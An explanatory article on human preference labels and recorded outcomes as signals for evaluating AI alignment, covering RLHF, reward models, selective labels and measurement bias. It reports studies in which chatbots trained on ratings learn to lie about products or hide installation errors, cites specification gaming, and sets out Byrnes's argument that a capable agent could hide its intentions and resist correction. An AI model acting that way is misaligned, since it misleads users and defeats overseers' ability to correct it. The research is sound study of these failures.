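# Human preference labels and observed outcomes as reference signals for evaluating AI alignment

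## What the two reference signals are

Evaluating the alignment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out whether the system does what people want or need from it. Evaluators usually compare the system's outputs with either human judgments, such as ratings, votes and choices between two answers, or records of events, such as test results, repaid loans and patients' recoveries. Developers also use both to train AI systems, so a flaw in the judgments or records can end up in the system itself.

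*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop that offers three products at a time and has a chatbot to help customers choose. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, for example. The chatbot has a table of the products' features, but the customer can't see it and has to ask. After the chat, the customer buys one of the products or leaves, and then rates the service from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).

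The researchers also score the decision itself by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. For a product that meets the requirement, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product in the shop divided by the price the customer paid. If the cheapest 8K set costs $1,000 and the customer pays $1,250 for a different 8K set, the score is 0.8.

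One chatbot in the experiment listed two products as having 8K resolution when neither did. A customer who believes such an answer may rate it 5, while the purchase scores −1. The rating accurately records how the advice seemed before the television arrived, and the purchase score accurately records whether the television met the customer's need. Liang and colleagues found that training a chatbot on the early ratings widened the gap between the ratings and the purchase scores.

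### Alignment, targets and proxies

Researchers use "alignment" in several ways, some of them incompatible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, in which an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its creators or operators intended. Since scientists know little about whether today's systems have coherent goals, most current research deals only with behaviour, and the document's working definition is "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This definition doesn't specify whose intention counts or what should happen when people intend something that is bad for them.

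Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separated six things that an AI system could align with. In the television shop they would come out roughly like this:

- Instructions: the chatbot answers the question exactly as the customer typed it.
- Intentions: the answer fits what the customer meant by the question.
- Revealed preferences: the advice follows what the customer's behaviour shows they tend to choose.
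- Informed preferences: the advice follows what the customer would choose if rational and in possession of the facts.
- Interests: the advice is good for the customer, which might mean a cheaper set or no set.
- Values: the chatbot does what it morally ought to do, which can bring in the claims of other people.

The purchase score comes close to measuring informed preferences, because it applies the customer's own requirement to the product's true features. The rating at the end of the chat depends on what the customer believed at the time. Gabriel doubts that preferences revealed through behaviour carry much authority. People choose things that harm them, sometimes because of addiction or a lack of information, and people who have lived with hardship may learn to want less than they deserve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts preferences as evidence about a person's values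 but rejects them as the target of alignment.

For scoring outputs, alignment can be defined more narrowly as the degree to which a system's outputs serve a stated target. The target is what the evaluator wants to know about, such as real benefit to the user or a patient's medical need. The reference signal is what the evaluator compares an output with to score it as good or bad. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for the score that guides a language model's training.

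Evaluators usually can't observe the target directly, so they use a proxy, a quantity they can measure instead. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the target and Y for the proxy. Several of the pairs below come from that paper. The pain and crime examples come from *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019).

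| Target | Proxy | What produces the record |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from shopping advice | Rating at the end of the chat | The customer's judgment |
| Job performance | Supervisor's review | The supervisor's judgment |
| Creditworthiness | Loan default | An event, once a lender has made the loan |
| Medical need | Cost of medical care | Spending on treatment |
| A patient's pain | Pain medication prescribed | A doctor's decision |
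| Crime | Arrest | A police decision |

Guerdan and colleagues treat human judgments as proxies too. When annotators mark an online comment as toxic, their labels are an indirect measurement of toxicity, just as a diagnostic test is an indirect measurement. The paper also points out that because Y* is never observed, developers can use held-out data to test how well a model predicts Y, but not whether Y is a good proxy for Y*. Testing the proxy requires other evidence, such as whether a model trained on it also performs well on several other proxies that experts consider relevant.

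### How people's judgments become scores

A preference label is a recorded human judgment of an output, either a rating or a choice between outputs. PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, contains ratings. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), up to four language models answered a person's opening message, and that person rated each answer from 1 to 100. The median spread of ratings within one conversation was 52 points.

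More often, developers ask for a comparison. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie, so the rater has to favor one answer. Developers commonly reduce these judgments to "A" or "B" before training, which discards how strongly the rater preferred one answer. They can also make comparisons from ratings by pairing the highest-rated answer to a question with a lower-rated one. Arena, a public website, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks for a vote. Frick and colleagues assembled 16,038 such comparisons from 6,120 people. Other products put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer.

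Comparing answers avoids the problem that one person's 70 may be another person's 85. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes comparisons as often easier and more reliable than scores on a scale. But they give less information. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer is only better than the others offered, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

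To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score, r, and ties the difference between two scores to the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.95 when A is three points ahead.

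In the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1, so a score of 12 does not mean that an answer is good. Two false answers can score 12 and 11 if raters find one of them more convincing. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of usefulness. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the formula to matching players in games, and argues that any method that ranks answers correctly would work for improving a language model.

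A reward model learns from preference labels to predict which output people would prefer. Developers usually build one by converting a language model to output a single score for each question and answer. During training, they show it pairs in which a person chose one answer and rejected the other, and adjust it to reduce a penalty, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), where log is the natural logarithm. If the model gives the chosen answer a 2 and the rejected answer a 1, the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the penalty is 1.31. Over many thousands of pairs, this raises the scores of the kinds of answer that people pick.

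Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. In Lambert's outline, a developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, collects preference labels, and fits a reward model to them. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People have not read most of these answers, and their scores are extrapolated from the pairs that raters did see, so a habit shared by the raters can affect the scores of many answers they never saw. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs, but they use the labels for the same purpose.

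### Kinds of outcome label

An outcome label records what happened. Some outcome labels record resolved events, such as whether a borrower defaulted or a forecast came true. These events are easy to interpret, but they take time to resolve, and an earlier decision may prevent them from occurring. For example, courts can observe re-arrest before trial only for defendants whom a judge released on bail. Statisticians call such records selective labels because they cover only the cases in which an earlier decision allowed the outcome to be observed.

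Other outcome labels measure effects on people. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares how users feel about sycophantic assistants, which agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, with how the assistants affect them. In one study, participants get AI feedback on their writing, and the researchers examine the revisions and the quality of the finished text. In the other, participants discuss three contested policy topics with an AI, and the researchers track their opinions and confidence. Effects are harder to establish than events because, as Guerdan and colleagues note, a record contains the result of the action someone took but not of the alternative. A patient who recovered after following a chatbot's advice might have recovered anyway, so researchers usually use a comparison group to find out whether the advice helped.

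Many datasets that appear to record outcomes actually record past decisions. Arrests are decisions by police, and prescriptions are decisions by doctors. These records reflect the habits of the officer or doctor as well as information about the suspect or patient. An AI system that learns to match the records also learns those habits.

Automated tests are the cheapest source of outcome labels. Frick and colleagues took questions from five existing benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and following precise instructions. They drew 32 answers to each question from the same language model and had software mark each answer as correct or incorrect. For programming questions, the software ran unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. For others, it matched text. The researchers then checked whether reward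 models gave the correct answers higher scores. They wanted this measure in addition to the Arena votes because a correctness check ignores style, so a wrong answer fails even if it is fluent. Developers also train models on such checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Borderline cases

A click is an observed action rather than a stated opinion, but companies mostly use clicks to infer what people want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) objects that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values. Time spent on a page is also an observed behavior that can be treated as a sign of preference, but it is harder to interpret because a long visit might mean interest or confusion. Clicks count as outcome labels only when the evaluator wants to know about clicking itself, as an advertiser may.

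Unit tests are nearly the opposite case. Running the code determines whether it passes, regardless of anyone's opinion, so the result is an outcome. But a person decided which behaviours the test checks. Lambert gives an example from outside programming, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Software can check the letter, but a developer who wanted to know whether the poem is good would have to ask a reader. Developers can still use the letter check to create "preference" data by labelling an answer that passes as chosen and one that fails as rejected. These labels have the same form as human preferences, although no person chose between the answers in any individual pair.

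In the shop study, Liang and colleagues also collected hindsight ratings, which are judgments that people give after seeing the consequences of the output. Buyers rated the chatbot after deciding, then learned whether the product met their requirement and rated the chatbot again. The second rating is still a preference label, since a person gives it and may be lenient or harsh, but it no longer depends on the customer guessing the product's features correctly. Customers who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so if bad advice had put them off a suitable television, they would not have found out.

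Votes of the same kind can serve as either signal, depending on the question. Frick and colleagues used Arena votes as preference labels when they tested whether reward models agreed with people about individual answers. They then trained language models with different reward models, put the resulting models on Arena, and used the new votes as the observed outcome for each reward model. They wanted to measure popularity with users, so votes were the right measure. Votes would be a weaker measure of whether users ended up better informed.

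### Noise, bias and a badly chosen outcome

Averaging many labels reduces random noise, which scatters them around the right value, but it does not correct systematic bias, which shifts them in one direction. Suppose some shopping advice deserves a 2 out of 5, but customers charmed by it give it a 4 on average, with individual ratings typically a point higher or lower. The average of 100 ratings will usually be within about 0.2 of 4, and the average of 10,000 within about 0.02. The extra ratings make the average more precise, but it is still about 2 points too high. Guerdan and colleagues link this to an older distinction in measurement theory between reliability (how consistent a measurement is) and validity (whether it captures what it is meant to).

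Suresh and Guttag illustrate the practical difference with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that learned from human ratings of job candidates and rarely predicts that a woman will be suitable. He adds data on many more women, but the model does not improve because the new ratings come from the same source and carry the same prejudice. This prejudice is an example of rater bias, a systematic difference between raters' judgments and the target, which adding more raters of the same kind does not remove.

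Disagreement among annotators does not show whether they have different preferences or are making mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If two readers prefer different goldfish poems, both labels may be accurate, and averaging them produces a score that suits neither reader. If a confident tone misleads all the annotators, they will agree on the wrong label.

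Outcome data can have a bias of their own even when they are measured perfectly. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, which arises when data accurately describe an unfair world. Arrests are a poor measure of crime, but even a perfect count of crimes could reflect the history that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods. Their other example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, and a search engine could reproduce that share exactly. Whether it should is a decision about what the search results are for, which can't be derived from the data. Gabriel makes the general point that studying what people do, or what they already believe, cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do.

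So a model can predict an outcome well even if that outcome is not a good one to pursue. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and colleagues proposed while studying child welfare. It involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asking what worries remain. The television shop could keep an error-free record of its sales and build a chatbot that predicts exactly which answers lead to a purchase, and those answers would still include the false one about 8K resolution.

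## What theory says about errors in each signal

For a single label, the distinction between random noise and systematic bias comes down to a sum:

label = target + systematic error + noise

Write b for the systematic error and σ² for the variance of the noise. If n people rate independently, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n

With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, this is 1.25 for a single label, 0.29 for 25 labels and 0.2501 for 10,000, so labels beyond the first few dozen barely reduce it. The formula assumes that the raters err independently. If they all read the same misleading instructions, their errors will be correlated, and averaging won't remove the part they share.

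A systematic error does not distort a comparison if it is the same for every output. Raters who add half a point to everything still rank the answers correctly. But an error that differs between outputs can change the ranking. Suppose answer A deserves a 3 and gets a 3, while answer B deserves a 2 but sounds so assured that it gets a 3.5. Training that favors high scores will then favor B, along with whatever produces the extra 1.5 points. So it matters a lot whether an AI system can change the size of the error through its output.

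### Raters who have to predict consequences

A customer who rates a chatbot before the television arrives has to guess how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues model this guess formally. In their model, a person talks to the AI, then acts and lives with the results. The person's utility is the total value of those results, with later ones counting for less. Nobody knows this total when the chat ends, but there are two ways to estimate it.

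The foresight value is the utility the person expects, given what they believe at the end of the chat. The hindsight value is the utility expected under a separate world model, a program that simulates what the person does next and the results. Because the chat shapes the person's beliefs, a chatbot can raise the foresight value without improving the outcome.

Suppose no TV in the shop has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot admits this, the customer leaves, and the purchase score is 0. A dishonest chatbot persuades the customer that a particular TV has a 90% chance of being 8K. A suitable purchase at that price would score 0.8 and an unsuitable one scores −1, so the customer expects 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest answer by foresight (0.62 against 0), but its actual score is −1 because the TV is not 8K.

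To fix this, Liang and colleagues simulate the purchase and show the rater the result before asking for a rating. They keep the chat out of the world model's input, so the chatbot's claims can't affect the prediction. The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. If it gives the set a 30% chance of being 8K, the expected score for buying it is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.46, which is still worse than leaving the shop. The lie would improve the expected score only if the world model put the chance above 56%. In the shop simulations, training on hindsight ratings turned the average purchase score from negative to positive.

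The separation removes the incentive to create false hopes in the rater, but errors in the world model can still do harm. If the simulation overrates one brand, a chatbot that can't change this error can still earn good ratings by steering customers towards that brand, and it might use false claims to do so.

The supporting theorem rests on further assumptions. The rater has to choose between outputs by the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the value of the results, with no credit left over for charm. The person's underlying preferences also stay fixed, so the model has no place for a chatbot that talks a customer into wanting something else. And the simulation has to run for long enough. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a step lies between 0 and 1, then stopping after N steps can distort the comparison by at most

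γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9, this value is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A buyer can see a television's resolution within minutes of unpacking it, but the results of choosing a university course may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture such long chains of events.

### Raters who see part of the work

A rater can also be wrong about what has already happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an assistant that installs graphics software while the user sees only a log. When an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or redirect it so the user never sees it. A user who finds no message might conclude that the assistant never attempted that installation, or that it hid a failure. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely, they rate the clean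 log higher, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

In the general model, raters form a belief about what happened from what they can see, and prefer the output with the higher expected value under that belief. RLHF then learns how good the work looks. Averaged over everything a system does, appearance and reality are related as follows:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

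The paper's main theorem follows from this equation. If no system both looks best and is best, the best-looking system has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so the last two terms must account for the difference. Either raters overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or raters underestimate it less while it performs worse, which the paper calls overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

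Overjustification is the less familiar fault. In another of the paper's examples, a software package installs silently when all goes well, and a suspicious user takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant learns to turn on long, detailed logs. The user dislikes reading them but still rates the assistant higher because they provide evidence that it did the work.

A rater who knew exactly how often the assistant hides errors, and who reasoned perfectly, would discount clean logs by the right amount on average. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic and instead studied what developers could learn if they knew the rater's beliefs and accounted for them. In four toy cases with a simulated rater, standard RLHF never found the best behavior, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those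 three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was also compatible with worse behavior.

Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, and the rater thinks the two cases equally likely. Comparisons between logs can then reveal only the average of the values the rater gives the two cases. If the average is 5, the rater might value both at 5, or might value open work at 9 and concealment at 1, or the reverse. More comparisons would not show which is true. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that the size of this ambiguity depends on the model of the rater's beliefs and not on the rater's actual values. In principle, developers could therefore work out, before paying for any labels, what the labels cannot reveal.

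### Raters who want different things

The models of foresight and partial observation both assume one person with fixed values, but preference datasets combine the judgments of many people, usually without recording who gave which label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the usual training method, given unlimited labels of this kind on randomly chosen pairs, produces a reward model that ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

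A Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other option head to head. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it wins 60% of its comparisons with each. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so the reward model puts B first. Without C in the dataset, the reward model would have put A first, so an answer that no rater ranks first can change which of the other two wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to pick an option that beats every other among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from the voting rule.

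The votes also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users, mostly from high-income families, say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are high-income, and the information causes each of them 1 unit of annoyance and gives each low-income user 20 units of benefit. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, so the chatbot should include the information, but 80% of users vote against it. If the benefit were only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave the information out, but the votes would be the same. No method that uses only the votes can give the right answer in both cases, and the paper proves that this problem is general.

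If the differences between people act like random noise of the same kind on every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average utility. Average utility isn't always the better guide, because it gives a lot of weight to a few people with extreme preferences. But developers who read a reward model's score as the average benefit to users are making an assumption they can't confirm from the labels. Raters, like voters, also have a reason to exaggerate or misreport their preferences under a Borda count.

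People who waver give away a little more information. A person who finds two answers nearly equal will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other, so the split of the votes carries some trace of how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far this helps. They let each person follow the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, from 0 to 1, multiplied by a number β that sets how reliably people choose what they like better. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method delivers, in the worst case. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

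(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

A person offered the best and worst possible answers picks the best 73% of the time at β = 1, where the limit is 1.08, and 99% of the time at β = 5, where the limit is 2.5. The worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their votes show which answer they prefer but hardly anything about how strongly they prefer it.

For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, roughly double the minimum possible, and it can grow exponentially when training also keeps the model close to its starting point, as developers usually do. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head votes. These figures are for the worst-case population, and distortion would be much lower in a population that broadly agrees.

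Knowing something about the raters helps more than collecting extra anonymous votes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also finds that the average over types of user can't be estimated from anonymous data, but offers an approximate method for datasets where each label is paired with another from the same person. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the system give different answers to different groups of users. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, their method reduced the worst-served group's distortion to 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. If group membership doesn't help predict what people like, the old limit still applies.

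Even without such information, developers can sometimes detect that labels mix several standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Their dataset combined labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the mixture. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of tests with prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted range cut that rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

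### How outcome records go wrong

Outcome labels don't depend on whether a rater was charmed, but they come out of a process too. Guerdan and colleagues draw that process as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. Imagine a clinic that sends nurses to visit some of its patients at home. The diagram has five parts:

- X, the information on file, such as age and past illnesses.
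- Z, what the nurse notices but nobody writes down, such as how frail a patient looks.
- D, the decision to visit or not.
- Y*, the target, here whether the patient becomes seriously ill within a year.
- Y, the proxy, here whether the file shows a hospital admission.

Arrows run from X and Z to D, because the nurse uses both. Arrows also run from D to Y* and Y, because a visit may prevent an illness or lead to an admission. A link joins Y* to Y, because illness usually, but not always, leaves a record. The diagram also connects X and Z with the outcome but leaves the direction open, because smoking may cause an illness and an illness may cause the entries in a medical file.

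Guerdan and colleagues use the diagram to identify five sources of what they call target variable bias, a systematic difference between the target and the recorded proxy.

Outcome measurement error affects the link from Y* to Y. Some patients fall ill and never reach a hospital, or go to one whose records the clinic can't see. If this happened equally often to everyone, the clinic would underestimate illness but could still rank its patients by risk. But it usually happens more to some people than to others.

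Intervention effects arise when a decision changes the outcome that is later recorded. Suppose that certain patients have a 50% risk of illness and that nurse visits cut it to 20%. If nurses visit all of them, the records show a 20% illness rate. This understates the risk without visits, and the more effective the visits are, the larger the error. A model trained on these records will predict a low risk for similar patients, and a clinic that relies on the prediction may stop the visits, which would return the risk to 50%.

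The clinic also has selective labels, because it never learns how a patient would have fared under the opposite decision about whether to visit. Selection bias makes this worse when the decision depended on the patient's characteristics. If nurses mostly visited people who lived nearby, nearly all the records of how patients fare without visits come from people who live far away, and a model trained on those records may fail for people who live nearby.

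Confounding arises when something not recorded in the files influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, nurses visit frail patients, who fall ill more often. If the files don't record frailty, an analyst who sees that visited patients are sicker afterwards could conclude that home visits cause illness.

Of the five, only measurement error can occur when the decision doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a moderator's view of an online comment doesn't change how toxic the comment was. Most decisions that institutions care about do affect the outcome, so the other four can occur.

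A system can predict recorded outcomes well and still be of little use. Knowing which students will drop out, for example, doesn't tell a school what would keep them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that evaluators should treat a prediction system as an intervention and measure what changes when people use it. The paper cites an observational study of a dropout warning system in Wisconsin, which suggested weak or no effects on students' success, and a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising program based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Prediction was only one part of the Georgia State program, which also gave students advising.

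### Outcomes that nobody observes

The selective-labels problem has a simple formula. Let x be what a lender knows about an applicant, and let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay a loan. Then

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x, accepted) × P(accepted | x) + P(Y = 1 | x, rejected) × P(rejected | x)

The lender's records supply every term except P(Y = 1 | x, rejected), the chance that a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose the lender accepts 60% of applicants with a certain profile and 90% of those repay. If q is the unknown repayment rate among the rejected, the rate for everyone with that profile is 0.54 + 0.4q, which could be anything from 54% to 94%. A developer who trains only on the accepted loans in effect assumes that q is 90%. That is too high if loan officers rejected applicants because of real warning signs in the interviews, and it may be too low if they rejected them out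 of prejudice.

A fixed cut-off makes matters worse, because the lender then accepts everyone with some profiles and nobody with others. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a case in which retraining goes as wrong as possible. Everyone in the population would repay, but the model slightly favors a type that makes up a tenth of applicants, and the cut-off excludes everyone else. The favored type repays, so each round of retraining strengthens the rule that selected them. If the model's single parameter can range from 0 to 5, retraining pushes it to 5, where the model gives the favored type a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else 0.7%. With labels for all applicants, the same procedure would have moved the parameter to 0 and treated the two types alike.

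This model looks excellent on the accepted loans. Adding more accepted loans would not help, because the lender did not reject applicants at random. Valdrighi and colleagues instead place an upper and a lower bound on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, and train the model against the worst case within those bounds. The remaining error shrinks as the bounds tighten and as the lender rejects fewer people. In a simulated lending market, the method performed nearly as well as training with every label. But setting useful bounds requires outside knowledge, such as data from earlier periods when the lender accepted similar people. Without it, the bounds are 0% and 100%.

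### False records and true records of unfair conditions

Even complete data can mislead if events are recorded more reliably for one group than for another. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups need treatment. The records contain no false cases, but they capture 90% of the true cases in group A and 60% in group B, perhaps because B's members live further from a clinic. The recorded rates are then 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% for group A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% for group B.

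An evaluator now compares two models on the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. One model predicts the true need, 20% for everybody. The other predicts 18% for A and 12% for B. When the recorded rate is r and the prediction is p, the expected score is

r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

The first term is the same for both models, so only the squared gap between the prediction and the record differs. For the correct model, the gap is 0.02 in group A and 0.08 in group B. Squared, these gaps add 0.0004 and 0.0064, or 0.0034 on average.

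| Brier score | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 20% for both, scored on the records | 0.1480 | 0.1120 | 0.1300 |
| Predicts 18% and 12%, scored on the records | 0.1476 | 0.1056 | 0.1266 |
| Predicts 20% for both, scored on true need | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Predicts 18% and 12%, scored on true need | 0.1604 | 0.1664 | 0.1634 |

The correct model scores 0.0034 worse than the wrong one when tested against the records, though it would score 0.0034 better if tested against the truth. Even with this small difference, the wrong model scores better more than 99% of the time with records on 1,000 people, and almost certainly would with a million. A clinic that used the wrong model to allocate treatment would give group B two-thirds as much as group A for the same need.

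The evaluator can't find the fault by studying the records more closely, because the records give only the recorded rate, which is the rate of need multiplied by the share of cases captured. A recorded rate of 12% could mean 20% need with 60% of cases captured, or 12% need with every case captured. Both would produce the same records, so no statistic computed from the records can distinguish them. Splitting each group by age or address leaves the same problem in each subgroup.

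The missing information has to come from another source, such as examinations of a random sample of people from both groups, whether or not they had sought care. Without such a sample, an evaluator can run what Guerdan and colleagues call a sensitivity analysis to see how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. If the records capture between 60% and 90% of cases in group B, the true need there lies between 13.3% and 20%. Comparing several proxies helps only if they fail in different ways. For example, hospital admissions and prescriptions would both miss people who never see a doctor.

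An accurate record of unfair conditions needs different treatment from the false records discussed above. Suppose the records in the example captured every case, and need really was 18% in group A and 30% in group B because B's housing is damp. The model that predicts these rates would then be right, and a clinic that wants to treat the sick should use it. A random sample would confirm the rates. The unfairness is in the housing, and whether it should affect a decision depends on the decision. The same accurate prediction supports sending more doctors to group B, which makes sense, and charging its members more for insurance because of their landlords' neglect, which is harder to defend.

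### Would rewards from the environment solve the problem?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI should move away from human judgment as its main source of reward. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert approves or rejects an action without seeing its effects. They write that such a signal isn't tied to reality and limits how well an AI can perform, because the AI can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They want "grounded rewards" that come from the environment. For example, a health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

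The complaint about prejudgement is consistent with the foresight model, which shows how a rater's predictions can go wrong and how an AI can exploit those errors. But raters limit an AI's performance less strictly than Silver and Sutton suggest. People can often recognize a good recipe or a clear explanation that they could not have produced, so raters limit an AI mainly where they can't see the merits of its work when they rate it.

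Silver and Sutton's best example is mathematics. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks each step. The outcome label there almost coincides with the target, because a sound checker accepts only valid proofs. Few of the other signals they list come as close. Profit, sales, likes and exam results, for example, are all proxies. A tutor rewarded for exam results may teach exam technique, and an agent rewarded for matching the records in the two-group example would learn that group B needs less care.

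Silver and Sutton also count some human reports made in hindsight as grounded, such as whether a cake tasted good or a headache got better. They object to judgments made before the consequences occur, so their objection doesn't apply to a good deal of human feedback.

They accept that no single signal would make an AI follow its user's wishes, so they propose a reward with two levels. At the lower level, the agent pursues a combination of measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter. At the upper level, the user's satisfaction adjusts the combination. If the agent starts to pursue something harmful, the user objects and the reward changes. They think this could stop a runaway paperclip-making AI before it used up the Earth's resources, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

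Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, replied that the plan leaves the central problem unsolved. He distinguishes two faults. In specification gaming, the agent gets the reward in a way that nobody wanted. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. In goal misgeneralization, the agent learns to value something other than the reward. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though the drug would be highly rewarding. A programmer who had chosen the reward would find such an agent hard to predict.

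Today developers deal with both faults by watching for bad behavior and changing the reward or the training. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle. It would then have a reason to hide its intentions and prevent developers from changing it. He thinks the two-level reward doesn't help because every combination of heart rate, sleep and steps would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible, such as forcing its user to exercise.

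Part of this argument holds without any assumptions about very advanced AI. Every grounded signal is a proxy unless it coincides with the target, and a weighted sum of proxies is another proxy, though it could be a better one if their errors offset each other. Byrnes makes the much stronger claim that every possible combination would be disastrous, and he supports it with examples rather than a proof. His claim is about systems that get nearly all their motives from reinforcement learning, keep learning as they act and make long-term plans. He thinks current language models are different, because most of their behavior comes from imitating human text. He also thinks a solution probably exists, because some capable and ambitious people are kind.

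The two sides differ most over whether correction will keep working. Silver and Sutton compare correction to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming them. It works only if people notice the problem in time and the agent lets them change its reward, and Silver and Sutton describe no mechanism for ensuring either. Byrnes describes how correction could fail, but his mechanism requires an agent with more foresight than any that developers have had to correct so far. The theory of partial observation gives his worry some support for less capable agents. The user's satisfaction at the upper level is a preference label, and training on what a user can see rewards good appearances even if the agent has no plan to resist anyone. Silver and Sutton want agents that work towards a goal for months or years, which would give people fewer chances to step in,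 and much of that work would happen where the user isn't looking.

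## What studies of preference data find about raters

The models of foresight and partial observation show how raters can go wrong, but not how often real raters do. Researchers have studied preference labels to find out. Some change one feature of a response and check whether people's choices change, while others search existing datasets for features shared by the responses that raters preferred.

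### Errors that raters miss

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited native English speakers through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online research. One group rated 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A second group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition or a false statement.

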